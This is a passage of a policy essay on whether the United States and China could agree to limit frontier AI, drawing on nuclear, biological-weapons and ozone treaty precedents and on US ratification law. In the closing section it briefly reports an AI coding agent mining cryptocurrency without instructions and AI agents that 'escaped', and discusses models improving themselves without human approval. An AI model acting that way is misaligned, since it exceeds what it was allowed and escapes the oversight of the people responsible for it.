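A US-China agreement and a broader international one are compatible in principle. In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee, and other countries then negotiated changes. The United States and China could likewise write an AI agreement first and open it to others later.

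Poorer countries would have good reasons to bargain over a treaty. Many have few advanced chips and little influence over the companies that make frontier models. If a treaty stopped development today, the United States and China would keep the best existing models, and other countries would depend on them. More than 140 countries sponsored a Chinese-led UN resolution in July 2024 on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure.

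The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives these countries another reason for caution. The nuclear powers promised in that treaty to share peaceful nuclear technology and pursue disarmament, and many governments believe they have not kept those promises. An AI treaty might attract more members if it guaranteed access to safe models and computing power from the start. These countries' participation also matters to the leading powers, because developers could move large training runs to any country outside the treaty that had enough chips and electricity.

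### Companies and definitions

AI companies influence which agreements seem possible, but they don't all want the same thing. Nvidia sells chips and has an interest in looser export controls, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants stricter ones. Other companies have gained from the idea of a race with China. Transformer notes that Palantir won defense contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. Some of the people describing the military competition therefore profit from it, though this doesn't show that the competition is imaginary.

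Leading the Future, a political fund whose major backers include OpenAI's president and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. Most of this money is meant to influence domestic rules, but it could also affect a treaty, because opponents could block one by persuading only 34 of 100 senators.

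Altman and Amodei have both called for cooperation with China. According to ChinaTechNews, Altman suggested in September that Trump and Xi should share a Nobel Peace Prize if they reached a deal, and said, "This is like a one-page document." One page would be enough to state a common aim, as the Bletchley Declaration did, but a binding limit also needs a definition of what it covers.

Companies have not settled that question among themselves. Leicht and Singer ask whether "paced" development should mean limits on models' capabilities, on computing power, or on the share of resources that goes to building new systems. They warn that the risk might be almost as high as before if one major developer refused to join. Without the government's approval, American antitrust law could also prevent competitors from agreeing to slow down.

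Arguments over definitions are partly arguments about who has to give up what, because each definition would burden some countries more than others. A cap on total computing power would restrict American companies the most, because they have more of it. A ban on distillation or on publishing model weights would mainly hurt Chinese companies. Even "leading in AI" is ambiguous, as Bauschard points out, since one country could have the most capable model while another uses AI in more factories. The American and Chinese governments also use "super intelligence" differently.

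### The Senate's two-thirds vote

Even if Trump and Xi signed a treaty, the Senate could block it. It rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might need to test its own weapons again. An AI treaty would raise similar doubts about secret data centers. The president has several alternatives to a treaty, but those that are easier to approve are usually also easier to abandon.

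| Route | Who approves it in the United States | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators voting | New START nuclear treaty, approved 71–26 in 2010 | One-third of senators plus one can block it |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each chamber, often after 60 senators vote to end debate | Interim US–Soviet limits on missiles, 1972 | It needs the House as well as the Senate |
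| Executive agreement | The president, within existing legal powers | Paris climate agreement, 2016 | A later president can usually withdraw |
| Political commitment | The president | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | It creates no legal duty |
| Parallel national steps | The president or Congress, depending on the step | US and Soviet withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Either country can reverse them |

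A president acting alone also has limited power over private companies. The president could promise in an executive agreement that no American developer would exceed a certain limit, but enforcing that promise would require legal authority. If Congress passed a law like the SAFE draft, which would let officials set limits on capability growth, the president could use that authority to carry out an international agreement. A domestic AI law might therefore matter more to an agreement with China than the agreement's legal form.

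A 1961 law also restricts agreements on military AI. It generally forbids the US president to commit the country to significant arms limits without a treaty or approval from Congress. Lawyers could dispute whether a frontier model counts as a weapon, but it would be hard to argue that a rule on autonomous drones falls outside the law.

In China, the Standing Committee of the legislature approves important treaties and is very unlikely to defy Xi. That makes approval easier but doesn't make compliance more certain, because Chinese courts and legislators are not independent enough to hold the government to its promises. Beijing has its own reason to doubt American promises, since Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

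### Three precedents

Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States would have given up its atomic bombs only after international control of nuclear activities was working. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament first and refused to give up its UN veto over punishments for violations. It was also building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to trust the United States while still behind it, during the most dangerous period. Amodei's proposal to widen the American lead while seeking cooperation has a similar weakness.

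China is in a stronger position today than the Soviet Union was in 1946, because it already has models close to the frontier. The first US–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles came in 1972, when both countries had large arsenals and satellites to count missile launchers. If that pattern holds for AI, a narrower gap between the US and China could make an agreement more likely, but it could also make the race closer.

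The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons, and most countries have joined. Governments found it fairly easy to accept because many generals considered such weapons unreliable, and the United States had renounced them in 1969. But the convention has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its program, which employed tens of thousands of people. An anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory in 1979 killed at least 66 people. In 2001, the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheaters and expose commercial secrets.

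The Biological Weapons Convention made biological weapons widely unacceptable even without inspections, and a similar ban on superintelligence might discourage investors and scientists. But governments want advanced AI much more than they wanted those weapons, so a ban without inspections would probably be harder to keep.

The Montreal Protocol succeeded under much better conditions. A few companies made most of the chemicals that damage ozone, and substitutes were becoming available. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits. American officials also expected the health benefits to greatly exceed the costs, which made restraint attractive whatever other countries did. The Senate approved the treaty 83–0 in 1988.

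The protocol's design also reduced the incentive to stay out. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with nonmembers, and poorer countries got extra time and later a fund to help pay for replacements. Cheating can be detected because it leaves traces in the air. In 2018, scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical, and others later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities cracked down.

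Frontier AI shares only some of these advantages. A few companies make the chips, and countries could restrict trade with nonmembers. But computation cannot be detected in the atmosphere, and nobody sells a safe substitute for a more capable general model. Specialized medical or scientific models could replace some of what countries would give up, which would make a limit easier to accept.

### Reasons to expect more cooperation

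In the two-country model, neither country has an incentive to race alone once doing so carries more than a 15 percent chance of disaster. Both governments have to believe the danger is real, but they don't have to like each other. Chinese officials have recently had more reason to believe it. Alibaba reported that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without instructions, and a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI's agents escaped. Xue Lan, who heads the government's expert committee on AI, said that models should not keep improving themselves without human involvement, according to ChinaTechNews.

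That is close to the speed limit Amodei proposed in November to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. An expert who advises the Chinese government and the head of a leading American developer thus want to prevent much the same thing. They might still disagree about how much human involvement is enough, and inspectors would need unusually close access to check it.

A crisis could make leaders more willing to compromise. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai thinks practical cooperation may require an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline and agreed to ban most nuclear tests within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. But an AI accident could increase distrust, especially if each government blamed the other's companies. China's intelligence chief has warned that certain countries could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons.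 Waiting for a crisis is also a poor plan if the first serious loss of control may be irreversible.

Limited deals would require smaller concessions from both sides. Neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to build biological weapons or criminals to use AI agents for fraud, and they could cooperate against these threats without losing much ground in the race. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News that Trump and Xi did not need a formal agreement at first and could create political space by acknowledging risks to both countries. Such deals would not slow frontier development, but they could give each government some evidence about whether the other keeps its word. That evidence matters if the main obstacle is fear of being the only one to hold back.

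Scientists can discuss more than government officials can. In Beijing in March 2024, Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Participants in unofficial talks say these meetings build understanding and prepare the way for official talks. American officials are more skeptical and allege that China sends spies to the meetings.

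In 1986, when the American and Soviet governments disagreed about whether anyone could verify a ban on nuclear tests, a private American group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences installed earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. The project showed that the Soviet government would allow foreign monitoring equipment on its territory. American and Chinese engineers could similarly try monitoring devices on a small, ordinary AI cluster in each country before either government agrees to any limits.
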